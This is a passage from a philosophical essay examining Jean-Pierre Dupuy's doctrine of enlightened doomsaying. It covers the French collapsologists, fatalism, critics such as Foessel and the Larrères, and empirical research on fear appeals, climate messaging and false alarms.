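The objection is harder to answer for enlightened doomsaying, because Dupuy deliberately does what Nordmann considers a mistake. Nordmann's point about limited attention also makes it more important to choose the right catastrophe to treat as real, and the doctrine doesn't help people choose.

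The French philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent agrees with Dupuy that ethics should be more than a list of likely consequences. In *Opening the Field of Nanoethics* (2010), she complains that the field relies on a single moral theory, consequentialism, and neglects duties and virtues. But she disagrees with him about what ethics should examine instead. In *Decentring Nanoethics toward Objects*, she argues that an ethics centred on the responsibility of designers revives the old ideal of man as lord of nature. She would rather treat artefacts as individual things with a life of their own. According to Goffi, she and Vanessa Nurock propose tracing how particular nanotechnological objects come into being and asking which values went into them.

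Someone applying her method to a radio tag for clothes would ask why its designers made it readable from several metres away, and who wanted it to keep working after the sale. A company could act on the answers next month. The method is less useful for judging what a hundred such objects will do together, the kind of effect that interests Dupuy.

### What Dupuy has written about AI

Dupuy has written a book about the ancestors of today's AI but seems to have written very little about today's AI. His most direct remarks, made in passing in 2006 in an essay on nanotechnology, are about artificial neurons and genetic algorithms. In the Metanexus essay he calls artificial intelligence the spearhead of the attempt to explain the mind as part of nature. He worries there about what people will think of themselves if they accept that they are machines, and hardly at all about machines that might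 act against them.

Dupuy's later work has mostly been on other topics. The journal's summary of *Time and catastrophe*, a 2023 interview with him, mentions complexity, risk and cognitive science among his subjects, but not AI. *Vertiges* is about Borges, and his recent courses at Stanford University have been on catastrophe and apocalyptic thinking. Readers who want a theory of autonomous AI based on his work therefore have to construct it themselves.

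Dupuy ends his 2006 essay with a thirteenth-century Jewish tale about the prophet Jeremiah, which he heard from Henri Atlan. Jeremiah makes an artificial man, a golem, who asks him whether he realizes what confusion he has caused, since from now on nobody who meets a stranger in the street will know whether God or Jeremiah made him. Jeremiah had not thought of this, and on the golem's advice he unmakes it. Jeremiah concludes that people should seek the knowledge to create a man but refrain from creating one.

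The other story, in the Metanexus essay, came from von Foerster. After the Second World War, a man in Vienna was in despair because his wife had survived a concentration camp but died months later. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl asked whether he would want an exact copy of her, with all her memories and jokes. The man said no, and began to recover. Dupuy takes this to mean that people love a particular person, not a list of characteristics.

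Dupuy told both stories about biology and nanotechnology, but they apply naturally to software that talks like a person, or like someone who has died. They are about deception and grief, though, and offer no guidance about a machine that pursues a goal its owner did not intend.

### Assemblers and neural networks

No one has built Drexler's assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that no one ever could, because the robot's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms one at a time. By 2006, Dupuy noted, Drexler himself seemed to have stopped taking the idea seriously. Nanotechnology became useful in less dramatic ways, such as in the fatty particles that carry some Covid-19 vaccines into cells.

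Synthetic biologists came closer to what Dupuy expected. He predicted in the Metanexus essay that they would soon make a cell with artificial DNA. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute put a complete synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. Six years later the institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, the fewest it could manage, and its scientists did not know what 149 of the genes did. They had built something they could not fully explain, as von Neumann had foreseen, but it lived in a laboratory dish and posed no threat.

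The description fits AI best. In 2006 Dupuy wrote that exploring what a complex structure can do might one day become the dominant form of engineering. Engineers now usually build AI this way, training networks instead of writing out their rules. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even the engineers behind systems like ChatGPT and DeepSeek acknowledge they do not fully understand how their models reach decisions.

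Dupuy was therefore right about the method, and he saw it when few people outside the field were paying attention to neural networks. He was less accurate about the motive, because AI companies do not generally want their models to be incomprehensible. They pay researchers to study what happens inside the models, and they train the models to follow instructions. They have accepted the obscurity because the method works, as a doctor may prescribe an effective drug before anyone understands its mechanism.

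But they do want machines that can act without detailed instructions. A customer who had to approve every step would save very little time, so a system that decides more for itself is worth more to him. To that extent, the product requires giving up some control. The manufacturer can still provide an off switch, but it only helps if somebody notices in time that the machine is doing something wrong.

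## Does enlightened doomsaying lead to fatalism?

Someone who thinks a disaster is bound to happen may see no point in fighting it. Dupuy wants people to treat catastrophe as fated and to fight it anyway, so he can be accused of fatalism. He has made the same accusation against a group of French writers who borrowed from him and expect industrial civilization to collapse soon.

### The collapsologists

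In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"), which became a best-seller in France. In an extract on the website Resilience, they say they named their subject "collapsology" with "a certain self-deprecating irony". They define collapse more mildly than the word suggests, as a process that ends with most people unable to get water, food, housing, clothing or energy at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law (quoted in Gillouard 2020, *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*).

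In *Introduction à la collapsologie*, Bonnet (2015) summarizes Servigne and Stevens's argument. Industrial societies depend on cheap oil, but oil takes more and more energy to extract. They think renewable energy can't replace it, because building the equipment takes oil and scarce metals. An oil shortage would cause a financial crisis on top of global warming and the loss of species. People have known about these dangers for forty years and carried on, so Servigne and Stevens think it is too late for an orderly transition. Bonnet says readers can take their book as one possible scenario or as a prediction, and thinks they mostly meant it as a prediction.

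Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, went further, writing in 2019 that the collapse of globalized society was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, give or take a few years. He was still warning of it in October 2024, in an interview that Calanni Rindina (2025) analyses in *L'hétérogénéité discursive comme dispositif rhétorique*. The year 2025 ended without a collapse, but this did not prove him wrong, because he had called it only "probable" in that year.

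The dates have a weak basis. In *Prospective, catastrophe et collapsologie*, Theys (2020) traces them largely to an article that compared real trends with the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth and found a good match. But the sudden downturn in the report's model depends partly on assuming that extraction becomes much more expensive once people have used half of all non-renewable resources. Shale oil has also made an early shortage less likely. Theys also cites Dupuy's point that complexity makes societies more robust as well as more fragile. A local crisis brings down the whole system only if it hits a major hub, which is not the most likely case.

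### Certain or necessary?

Servigne and Stevens accept Jonas's view that people prophesy doom to avert it, but add that after 35 years it will be very hard to avert. Like Dupuy, they hold that catastrophes often seem possible only in retrospect, which Footnotes2Plato's *How Everything Can Collapse* (2021) highlights as "inverse temporality". They sound very much like enlightened doomsayers when they write that collapse is certain and therefore not tragic, because saying so makes it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences.

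Dupuy disagrees. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) complains that collapsologists confuse the certain, which concerns what somebody knows, with the necessary, which concerns the event itself. A juror may be certain that a man robbed a bank, although the man could have stayed at home. Conversely, a large number may be necessarily prime although nobody has checked. Dupuy says collapsologists credit him with the claim that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain, which he calls absurd.

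Dupuy thinks the confusion matters because a scientist who declares collapse certain on the basis of data speaks as an outside observer. She reports where the trends lead but leaves out how people will react when they hear her. Dupuy's prophet has to take that reaction into account and announce a future that is both necessary and undetermined, so that people fear the catastrophe but keep hoping. Dupuy accuses the collapsologists of announcing a destiny and then stopping, "frozen in their impotence", although they can plainly influence public opinion.

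Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and so do people who are certain of peace, because they become careless. Jaspers thought that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally. This is a good argument against Cochet, who wrote that humans can now alter their fatal trajectory only marginally. But it doesn't support projected time, because a person can keep a danger constantly in mind while believing that the future is open.

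Dupuy is also a little hard on readers who misunderstood him. Most people who hear that a catastrophe is necessary will conclude that it is certain. Dupuy's 2002 book has the word "certain" in its subtitle, and according to Gillouard, Jonas told people to treat a possible apocalypse "as a certainty" when making decisions.

### A dispute about two kinds of disaster

In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, Declerck and Macraigne (2025) conclude that the quarrel is largely unfounded. They argue that Servigne and Stevens misunderstood the ideas they took up from Dupuy, that he misunderstood theirs when he rejected them, and that both misunderstandings come from what each side assumes a catastrophe is. As an alternative, they draw on the distinction between events and situations made by Gaston Berger, the philosopher who founded the French school of foresight in the 1950s.

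A dam break is an event that happens at a particular time, while a valley's dependence on an old dam that nobody inspects is a situation that lasts. An engineer can describe that situation, and start to change it, without predicting when the dam will break.

This distinction helps to explain the quarrel. Dupuy's model is nuclear war, an event that people may be able to postpone forever. Servigne and Stevens mostly describe a situation in which shops and water companies no longer serve most people. Gillouard notes that their definition covers both the shortage and the process that leads to it, so they can say that collapse has begun and that it is still to come. They want to make life in that situation bearable rather than prevent it, which brings them closer than Dupuy to Anders's Noah with his ark.

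Foresight specialists already combine an open future with a fixed one. According to Theys, they first set out many possible futures, then choose a goal and work back to the steps that would lead there. A city might decide that nobody should die in a flood in 2050, and work out which streets it must stop building on by 2030. Theys finds this method fairly close to Dupuy's loop between present and future, except that it uses both occurring time and projected time.

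Theys also admits that Dupuy's criticism of forecasters, Theys's own profession, has some merit. Forecasters have described environmental catastrophes since the 1960s, but nearly always alongside a happier scenario that softened the effect. People heard the Club of Rome's warning but immediately rejected it because it seemed to offer no workable alternative. Forecasters therefore have to frighten people without leaving them helpless, which Theys acknowledges is rarely achieved.

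### Is effort pointless if the future is fixed?

Ancient philosophers knew the case for fatalism as the Idle Argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, you will die either way, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Dupuy can say something similar, since in projected time people's actions cause the fixed future, and so its being fixed does not make all effort useless.

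But Chrysippus's patient is fated to recover, which is what he wants. If he were fated to die, it would not comfort him to learn that his treatment was part of how his death came about. Massé's planners were like the patient who recovers, because they fixed a future that people wanted. A prophet of doom is in the position of the patient fated to die, and Dupuy escapes it only by including both the catastrophe and its absence in the future. Gillouard objects that this brings back the several possible futures that projected time was supposed to remove.

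In 2020 Dupuy moved further from fatalism. He compared a good prophecy of doom to a court judgment published with a dissenting opinion, like the "minority report" in Philip K. Dick's story. He now wants the prophet to announce a happy future in which people avoid the disaster, with the disaster visible only "as a watermark". He illustrates this with his daughter's flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which she took the day before an aircraft on the same service disappeared over the Atlantic. He was still shaken years later, though he would not have been if she had flown a year earlier.

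This version would discourage hardly anyone, but it may not alarm many people either, because the catastrophe appears only as a watermark. In 2002 Dupuy asked for an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people, and Noah openly mourned those who were going to die. The charge of fatalism is therefore strongest against Cochet, weaker against Dupuy's 2002 position, and very weak against his 2020 position, which gives up much of the shock that made the doctrine distinctive.

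Being sure of a disaster does not always make people passive. In 1934 the French philosopher Simone Weil compared her contemporaries to passengers in a driverless car racing across rough country. She expected modern society to break down, perhaps in decades or centuries, yet she worked against oppression until she died. According to Bookforum's *A Beginner's Guide to End Times*, the collapsologists Servigne and Stevens think the end of the world would leave people with nothing to do, but a collapse requires hard work because survivors will have to build small communities that rely on mutual aid. Theys replies that such work can be a way of giving up if people find it easier to accept the end of the world than to take the radical measures that might prevent it.

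### One collapse or many struggles?

The philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist and sociologist Raphaël Larrère attacked collapsology in *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("The worst is not certain", 2020). In an interview with André (2020), they object to the idea of a single global collapse. They say a stock-market crash would hurt rich countries far more than Burkina Faso, while a drought would hurt Burkina Faso far more. People who expect the whole system to fail at once also tend to think that only very small communities can survive, so they overlook what states can do, such as running hospitals.

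The Larrères would rather study particular struggles, such as those in the Environmental Justice Atlas, a worldwide record of local conflicts over mines, dams and pollution. They complain that collapsologists borrow projects like permaculture and transition towns but drop the projects' aim of changing society. They compare collapsologists' meetings to Alcoholics Anonymous, which helps individual drinkers but has never solved alcoholism as a social problem. In a review of their book, the French agriculture ministry points out another contradiction, that collapsologists describe the earth as too complex to predict and then predict a single outcome.

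The Larrères distinguish foresters who exaggerated a danger to get attention, thinkers who imagine a catastrophe in order to avoid it, and collapsologists who want people to adapt to it. They place Dupuy with Jonas among the thinkers. In the late nineteenth century, the foresters told the French that an axe in the forest could cause a flood, and they succeeded in getting parliament to pass laws to replant the mountains.

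Dupuy avoids the contradiction in the ministry's review because he makes uncertainty part of his doctrine. The complaint about local struggles partly applies to him. He usually writes about "the" catastrophe and what "we" must do, which suits nuclear war much better than climate change. He could reply that his method does not require a global disaster, since a village can treat the loss of its own well as fated. But the villagers would then need to find out who is taking the water, and his method does not help them do that.

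### Guilt, fear and the loss of politics

The essayist Pascal Bruckner, in *The Fanaticism of the Apocalypse* (2011, in English 2013), accuses environmentalists of turning ecology into a cult of guilt and fear, in which humanity has sinned against the earth and must do penance. This charge fits Jonas better than Dupuy. Gillouard quotes Jonas's definition of the feeling of responsibility as "a mixture of fear and guilt", which people feel when they imagine their future victims accusing them. Dupuy gave up this appeal to future generations. He also holds that people don't fear a catastrophe they don't believe in, so he can hardly think that frightening them is enough.

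A better answer to Bruckner is that frightening or shaming people can be justified if the danger is real. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer may make him feel afraid and guilty, but that does not make her warning cult-like. Bruckner's criticism applies to writers who welcome disaster as a punishment or a cleansing. Some collapsologists come close to this when they present collapse as an escape from a way of life that deserved to end.

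The philosopher Michaël Foessel makes a more serious criticism in *Après la fin du monde* ("After the end of the world", 2012). He argues that obsession with the end empties politics of content, because people who care only about survival stop arguing about what kind of world they want. Chollet and Felli, in *Le catastrophisme écologique contre la démocratie*, add that talk of a catastrophic future often hides a political programme for the present. A minister who says there is no choice but to protect the planet has usually still chosen how to do it, for example by taxing petrol rather than flights.

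Dupuy's best answer is that a community can be its own prophet. In his 2020 essay, he describes a version of the doctrine in which a group, or its representatives, agrees on the future it will treat as fixed. That future is then a convention rather than a fate imposed from outside. Theys similarly hopes that the possibility of catastrophe will lead to fuller democratic debate about alternatives, and names several French researchers who have followed Anders and Dupuy in this direction.

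This answers Foessel only in part. Unlike Massé's plan, which set targets for firms, an image of catastrophe shows people only what to avoid. A country can avoid dangerous warming with or without nuclear power, and with high taxes on the rich or strict rationing for everyone. People still have to debate these choices, and a government that calls the catastrophe fated may find it easier to cut that debate short, which the doctrine neither requires nor rules out.

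### People who expect to escape

Corry Shores objected that people who profit from the present course have little reason to coordinate around Dupuy's image of the future, and that some of them, like the rich man with his bunker, expect to escape. The sociologist Bruno Latour had offered a similar "political fiction", in which the ruling classes decided in the 1980s that the earth no longer had room for everyone and stopped pretending to share a future with the rest. He compared them to first-class passengers on the *Titanic* who take the lifeboats and ask the orchestra to keep playing. The philosopher Pierre-Henri Castel imagined that the rich and powerful already consider the end certain and intend to enjoy themselves until it comes.

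Gillouard thinks such stories are useful in a way that Jonas and Dupuy neglected, because they make people angry with those most responsible as well as afraid. But the stories are thought experiments, and a reader who takes them literally may end up believing a conspiracy theory. The objection depends only on a more modest claim, that an oil company's shareholders would lose more from a rapid end to oil than a farmer in Bangladesh would, and have more influence over whether it happens.

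Dupuy has a fairly good reply about nuclear war, since very few people could expect to live well after one. For climate change, his best reply is that coordination doesn't have to be unanimous. Massé's planners were backed by a state that could lend money to firms that cooperated, and a parliament can pass a carbon tax over the objections of those who will pay it. But then the coordination comes from a majority and a tax, and the opponents don't need to share the image of the future.

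Pelopidas (2008), in *De l'incrédulité à l'action*, observed that Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics. *Diabolical Diagramming* reports Pelopidas's worry that people who see how hard the doctrine would be to carry out may sit back and hope for luck. Dupuy concedes in *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* that "enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action".

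That defence would be adequate for most works of metaphysics, but not for Dupuy's. He recommends projected time because it is useful for preventing catastrophes, so he should explain who would use it and how. This criticism applies to the doctrine itself, but less to collapsologists, who at least tell their readers to grow food and get to know their neighbours.

### Shores's alternative

Shores builds an alternative from the work of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who was interested in how the painter Francis Bacon used accidents. Bacon would begin a recognizable picture, then throw paint at part of it or scrub it with a rag, and study the marks to see what else the picture might become. One canvas began as a bird landing in a field and ended as a hanging carcass with an umbrella. Deleuze called the disturbed area a "diagram", a word he also used for a pattern of power in society.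 He thought such a pattern could change from many points because power runs through every relationship, not only from the top down.

Shores combines this with Deleuze's example of an ancient sea battle. Until one side wins, each navy is pulling events towards a different future, and a small accident may determine which one happens. Shores proposes that climate activists should cause small, well-aimed disruptions that spread and weaken the hold of fossil-fuel interests, which he calls "diabolical diagramming". His example is advice from the protest movement Extinction Rebellion on how to block a road so that delayed drivers are more likely to join the protest than resent it.

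Shores pictures time as branching, so Dupuy would expect his view to make people complacent. Shores answers that he is writing for people who already think they are losing. He responds to the worry that relying on chance is dangerous by arguing that when the odds strongly favour catastrophe, making the outcome less certain lowers the risk.

The second answer depends on the odds. If the chance of catastrophe is 90%, a disruption that moves it towards 50% is a great improvement, but if the chance is 10%, moving it towards 50% makes matters much worse. Activists would need a good forecast to know whether to disrupt anything. A blocked road may also turn drivers against the protesters, and society can't start again from scratch. Still, Shores has found a real limit to Dupuy's doctrine. Telling people that disaster is fated may shake the complacent, but it is poor advice for people close to giving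 up.

### A long whimper

Gillouard argues that enlightened doomsaying suits disasters that a single accident could set off, such as nuclear war, but not gradual ones. Millions of people warm the climate in their daily lives, so there is no single fatal error for them to keep postponing.

Dupuy has since written about gradual disaster himself. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, whose title adapts T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper, Dupuy (2022) suggests that people should perhaps fear a long worsening of present troubles more than a sudden end. He thinks governments will probably fail to cut emissions enough, and he rejects large-scale climate engineering as more of the pride that caused the problem. That leaves adaptation, which he considers the most likely outcome and the least cheerful, because people can get used to almost any degree of misery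 and oppression.

Dupuy's example is Easter Island. In the version the American writer Jared Diamond made famous, the islanders cut down their trees and destroyed their own society. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blame the loss of the trees on rats that arrived in the settlers' canoes and multiplied. Without trees the islanders had no wood for canoes and could no longer fish in deep water, but they did not starve, because they could eat the rats. Hunt and Lipo consider this a successful adaptation, but Dupuy objects that the people survived while their society and its gods disappeared, and he asks whether this is how we want to live.

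The question is good, but it brings him close to Foessel's position, because nobody can answer it by pointing to survival. It also supports Gillouard's objection. Noah could not name a day by which a slow decline "will have happened", and people who adapt a little every year may never notice a catastrophe they could have treated as fated.

Dupuy also considers slow processes that end abruptly, using a parable by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in thick fog across a body of water that may be a pond, a lake or an ocean. If the chance that the crossing takes more than *t* days is 1/*t*², for any *t* above 1, then a sailor who has been out for ten days without reaching the far shore can expect ten more on average, and after a hundred days, a hundred more. He is therefore most confident of a long voyage just before he arrives. Dupuy thinks Bernard Madoff, whose fraud lasted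 for decades, felt the same kind of confidence, and that believers in technical progress do too.

But the sailor is reasoning correctly. On average, sailors who have been out for a hundred days have a hundred more to go, so the parable can't show that any of them should expect to reach shore tomorrow. It does explain why a disaster can surprise people who were thinking sensibly. Dupuy says that a financial bubble is certain to crash and only the date is unknown. Servigne and Stevens say something very similar about industrial civilization.

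Dupuy's last example, which he calls very conjectural, comes from the investor Peter Thiel. Suppose an investor privately thinks that capitalism has a 10% chance of surviving, and that if it does, a share will be worth $100. The share should be worth about $10 to him. But if capitalism fails, his money will be worthless whatever he does, so he considers only the futures in which it survives, and pays close to $100. Thiel thinks investors behaved this way in the bubbles of the 1990s and 2000s. Dupuy takes the example as support for thinking openly about catastrophe, because these investors did so only in secret. But it also counts against his claim that people fail to act because they don't believe in the catastrophe, since Thiel's investors do believe in it and respond by buying shares.

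## Do alarming warnings help to avert what they warn of?

Dupuy recommends projected time because it is useful, so the case for it depends on behaviour that psychologists can measure. Nobody seems to have tested projected time directly. Researchers could tell some townspeople that a flood will have destroyed their town, barring an accident, and tell others that a flood will destroy it unless they raise the dikes, then compare how many in each group turn up to help. Existing research covers only parts of the question, such as whether frightening messages change what people do and whether people stop listening after false alarms.

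### Fear with a remedy

Psychologists call a message that tries to frighten people into protecting themselves a fear appeal. A leaflet might describe how tetanus kills, then urge readers to get vaccinated. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person in the frightened group scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

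The effect is modest, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, contrary to an old theory that too much fear makes people avoid the message. Fear appeals worked better at getting people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than at getting them to make a repeated effort, such as exercising, which is closer to what preventing climate change requires.

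Fear appeals also worked better when they included a statement that the remedy was effective or that people could carry it out. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured behaviour, and found just six. In those, a threat changed what people did only when they had an effective remedy that they could use (*d* = 0.31). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to examine the two kinds of reassurance separately. Telling people that the remedy worked made a fear appeal stronger, but telling them that they could carry it out made no difference.

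Anders's Noah tells his listeners that they are dead and offers no such reassurance. The carpenter has to work out for himself that building an ark might help.

Most of these experiments concern personal health, and many measure only what people say they intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that checked whether people got the vaccine. In that study, the frightening version of the message made no difference.

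### Gloom about the climate

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested messages about climate change, a danger much closer to Dupuy's subject. They assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven exercises or to a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a dull number-sorting task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished.

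A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who read it planted fewer trees, and those who doubted climate change became less willing to support climate policies. Belief rose most, by 2.3 points out of 100, after an exercise that made climate change feel closer to people's own lives.

In another exercise, people wrote a letter for a child they knew to read in the future, describing what they were doing for the climate now. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points, the largest gain on that measure, but it also reduced tree planting. The exercises that reduced planting took the longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some of the negative effects remained after they adjusted for the time taken. They suggest that reminders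 of how bad things are may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, which counts against the view that people fail to act because they do not believe. Dupuy could reply that agreeing with a sentence on a screen is only what he calls knowing, not believing, and that Bergson would have agreed in July 1914 that war was probable. But he would then need a way to measure belief other than by whether people act, because otherwise his explanation of inaction would be true by definition.

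An American experiment gives Dupuy more support. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of seventeen exercises on 7,624 adults. The exercise that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine living in a bad future caused by a failure to deal with climate change. Writing to a child came second, and imagining a good future had no clear effect. This is good evidence for Jonas's view that people should picture the worst, and it supports Dupuy's idea that people need to experience a disaster in imagination as well as know about it. However, participants imagined a disaster that people could still prevent, and the experiment measured intentions, not effort.

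Rachel O'Boyle, Tyler Shores and Sander van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative headlines were on a scale from 1 to 7. People given no preparation rated ordinary climate headlines 3.31 on average and gloomier ones 4.40. Those who found the gloomy headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment, and O'Boyle and colleagues advise campaigners to reconsider gloomy messages. But people who already dislike climate policy may both distrust such headlines and intend to do little.

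Their own experiment suggests this. Half the participants first watched a video about emotional manipulation, and then rated the gloomy headlines at 5.34. Intentions averaged 3.32 on a five-point scale with the video and 3.28 without it. If distrust itself lowered intentions as much as the correlation implies, the video should have reduced them by about 0.12.

How people respond to expecting the end of the world may depend on what kind of end they expect. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study in which the details of people's beliefs predicted whether they wanted to prevent a global crisis or ignore it.

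### Averted disaster or false alarm?

These experiments lasted minutes. Historical warnings cover longer periods, but they bring back the doomsayer's dilemma, because a warning that works leaves no disaster to prove it right. The usual way to deal with this is to look at places or systems that faced the same danger and did little about it. If they came to harm, the warning was probably justified. If they stayed safe, it was probably a false alarm, provided they really faced the same danger and nobody else's precautions protected them.

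In early 1976 a new strain of swine influenza infected more than two hundred soldiers at Fort Dix, an American army base, and killed one. Scientists feared another pandemic like that of 1918, and the health secretary, David Mathews, passed on projections that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because a small number of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

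The epidemic never came. The vaccine can't be the reason, because most Americans did not receive it and most other countries vaccinated hardly anyone, yet the virus did not spread among the unvaccinated. The forecast was therefore a false alarm. Preparing was not foolish just because the forecast was wrong. But Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, argued for storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. This would still have protected people, and it would have cost less if the forecast was wrong.

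The year-2000 computer fault is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail, and companies and governments spent years repairing their software. A Project Syndicate essay on doomsday prophecies puts the cost to the United States alone at $300 billion, though in 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated it at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began.

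Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures, which suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But the comparison is weaker than it is for influenza, because some of these countries relied less on computers and all of them used imported software that other people had already repaired. The fault was certainly real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented many errors of this kind, though probably not a collapse of civilization, and for less critical systems, waiting and fixing whatever broke might have been cheaper.

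Nobody can compare the ozone layer with one left unprotected, because there is only one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening over Antarctica every spring, a worse loss than anyone had forecast. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it phased out almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons. Chlorine in the stratosphere has declined since the late 1990s, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

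Without a comparison, the evidence here has to come from chemistry. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Scientists can put such reactions into a computer model, check it against the ozone they have measured, and then run it as if there had been no treaty. In a simulation published in 2009, a world that had kept increasing its use of these chemicals lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. This is strong evidence that people averted a disaster.

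The warnings about ozone were conditional. Molina and Rowland did not say the ozone layer was doomed, and manufacturers were able to develop substitutes. Based on research on fear appeals, we would expect this of a successful warning, though one success can't show that a fatalistic warning would have failed.

### After a false alarm

Carnation, a small town in Washington state, lies below a large dam. In July 2020 a maintenance crew set off the dam's alarm by mistake. A siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed in four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody joined him. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the town's centre for older people used the experience to improve its evacuation plans.

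Studies of tornadoes are similarly mixed. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, after allowing for the strength of the tornado. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

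Both surveys found that people have little idea how many false alarms their county has had. If so, it is unclear how the number could influence them, and some other difference between the counties may explain the extra deaths.

People's beliefs about false alarms may affect whether they evacuate more than the actual number of false alarms does. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, whatever the record in their area. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come. Jonas wanted people to react this way instead of mocking the alarmist.

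A true warning can restore some of the trust lost to a false one. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* reports an experiment in which drivers received alerts about approaching emergency vehicles. Drivers whose first alert had been false took 8.45 seconds to respond to the next, true alert, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert had been true. By the second true alert, the delay among drivers who had started with a false one had fallen to 3.95 seconds. Someone who warns of nuclear war can't regain trust this way, because the war would have to happen before the warning proved true.

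The wording of a warning therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence on wording goes against Dupuy. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people lose confidence fastest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of increased risk. University of Washington researchers found that weather warnings worked best when they stated a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Dupuy's prophet instead announces as a certainty that the flood will have happened by Friday.

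### Certain doom or avoidable danger?

A 2015 experiment by Ballard and Lewandowsky comes closest to testing "when, not if". Some people read that temperatures would rise by an uncertain amount by 2065, and others that they would rise by a definite amount at an uncertain date. The second group was surer that warming would come and more concerned about it, as Dupuy would expect. But Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues found no difference in effect between the two wordings in two further studies (*Two failures to replicate Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015)*).

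One kind of certainty does seem to help in a laboratory game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group $40. Over ten rounds, the players could pay into a common fund to prevent a catastrophe. If the fund ended below a threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money.

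When players knew that the threshold was $120, or $20 each, nine of ten groups raised enough. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, three of ten groups raised $120. In another version, players learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and seven of ten groups raised $120. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance, but an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg also found that cooperation collapsed unless players knew the threshold fairly precisely.

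These players were certain about what would happen if they paid too little and about how much would be enough. If they had been certain that the catastrophe would happen, they would have had an incentive to pay nothing. A player who expects the group to fail whatever she does can expect to end up with $4 if she pays nothing and $2 if she pays her $20 share.

Dupuy could object that his prophet never says effort is useless, and that the words "barring an accident" leave room for hope. But the research on fear appeals suggests that a warning should explain what people can do and why it will work, and those words explain neither.

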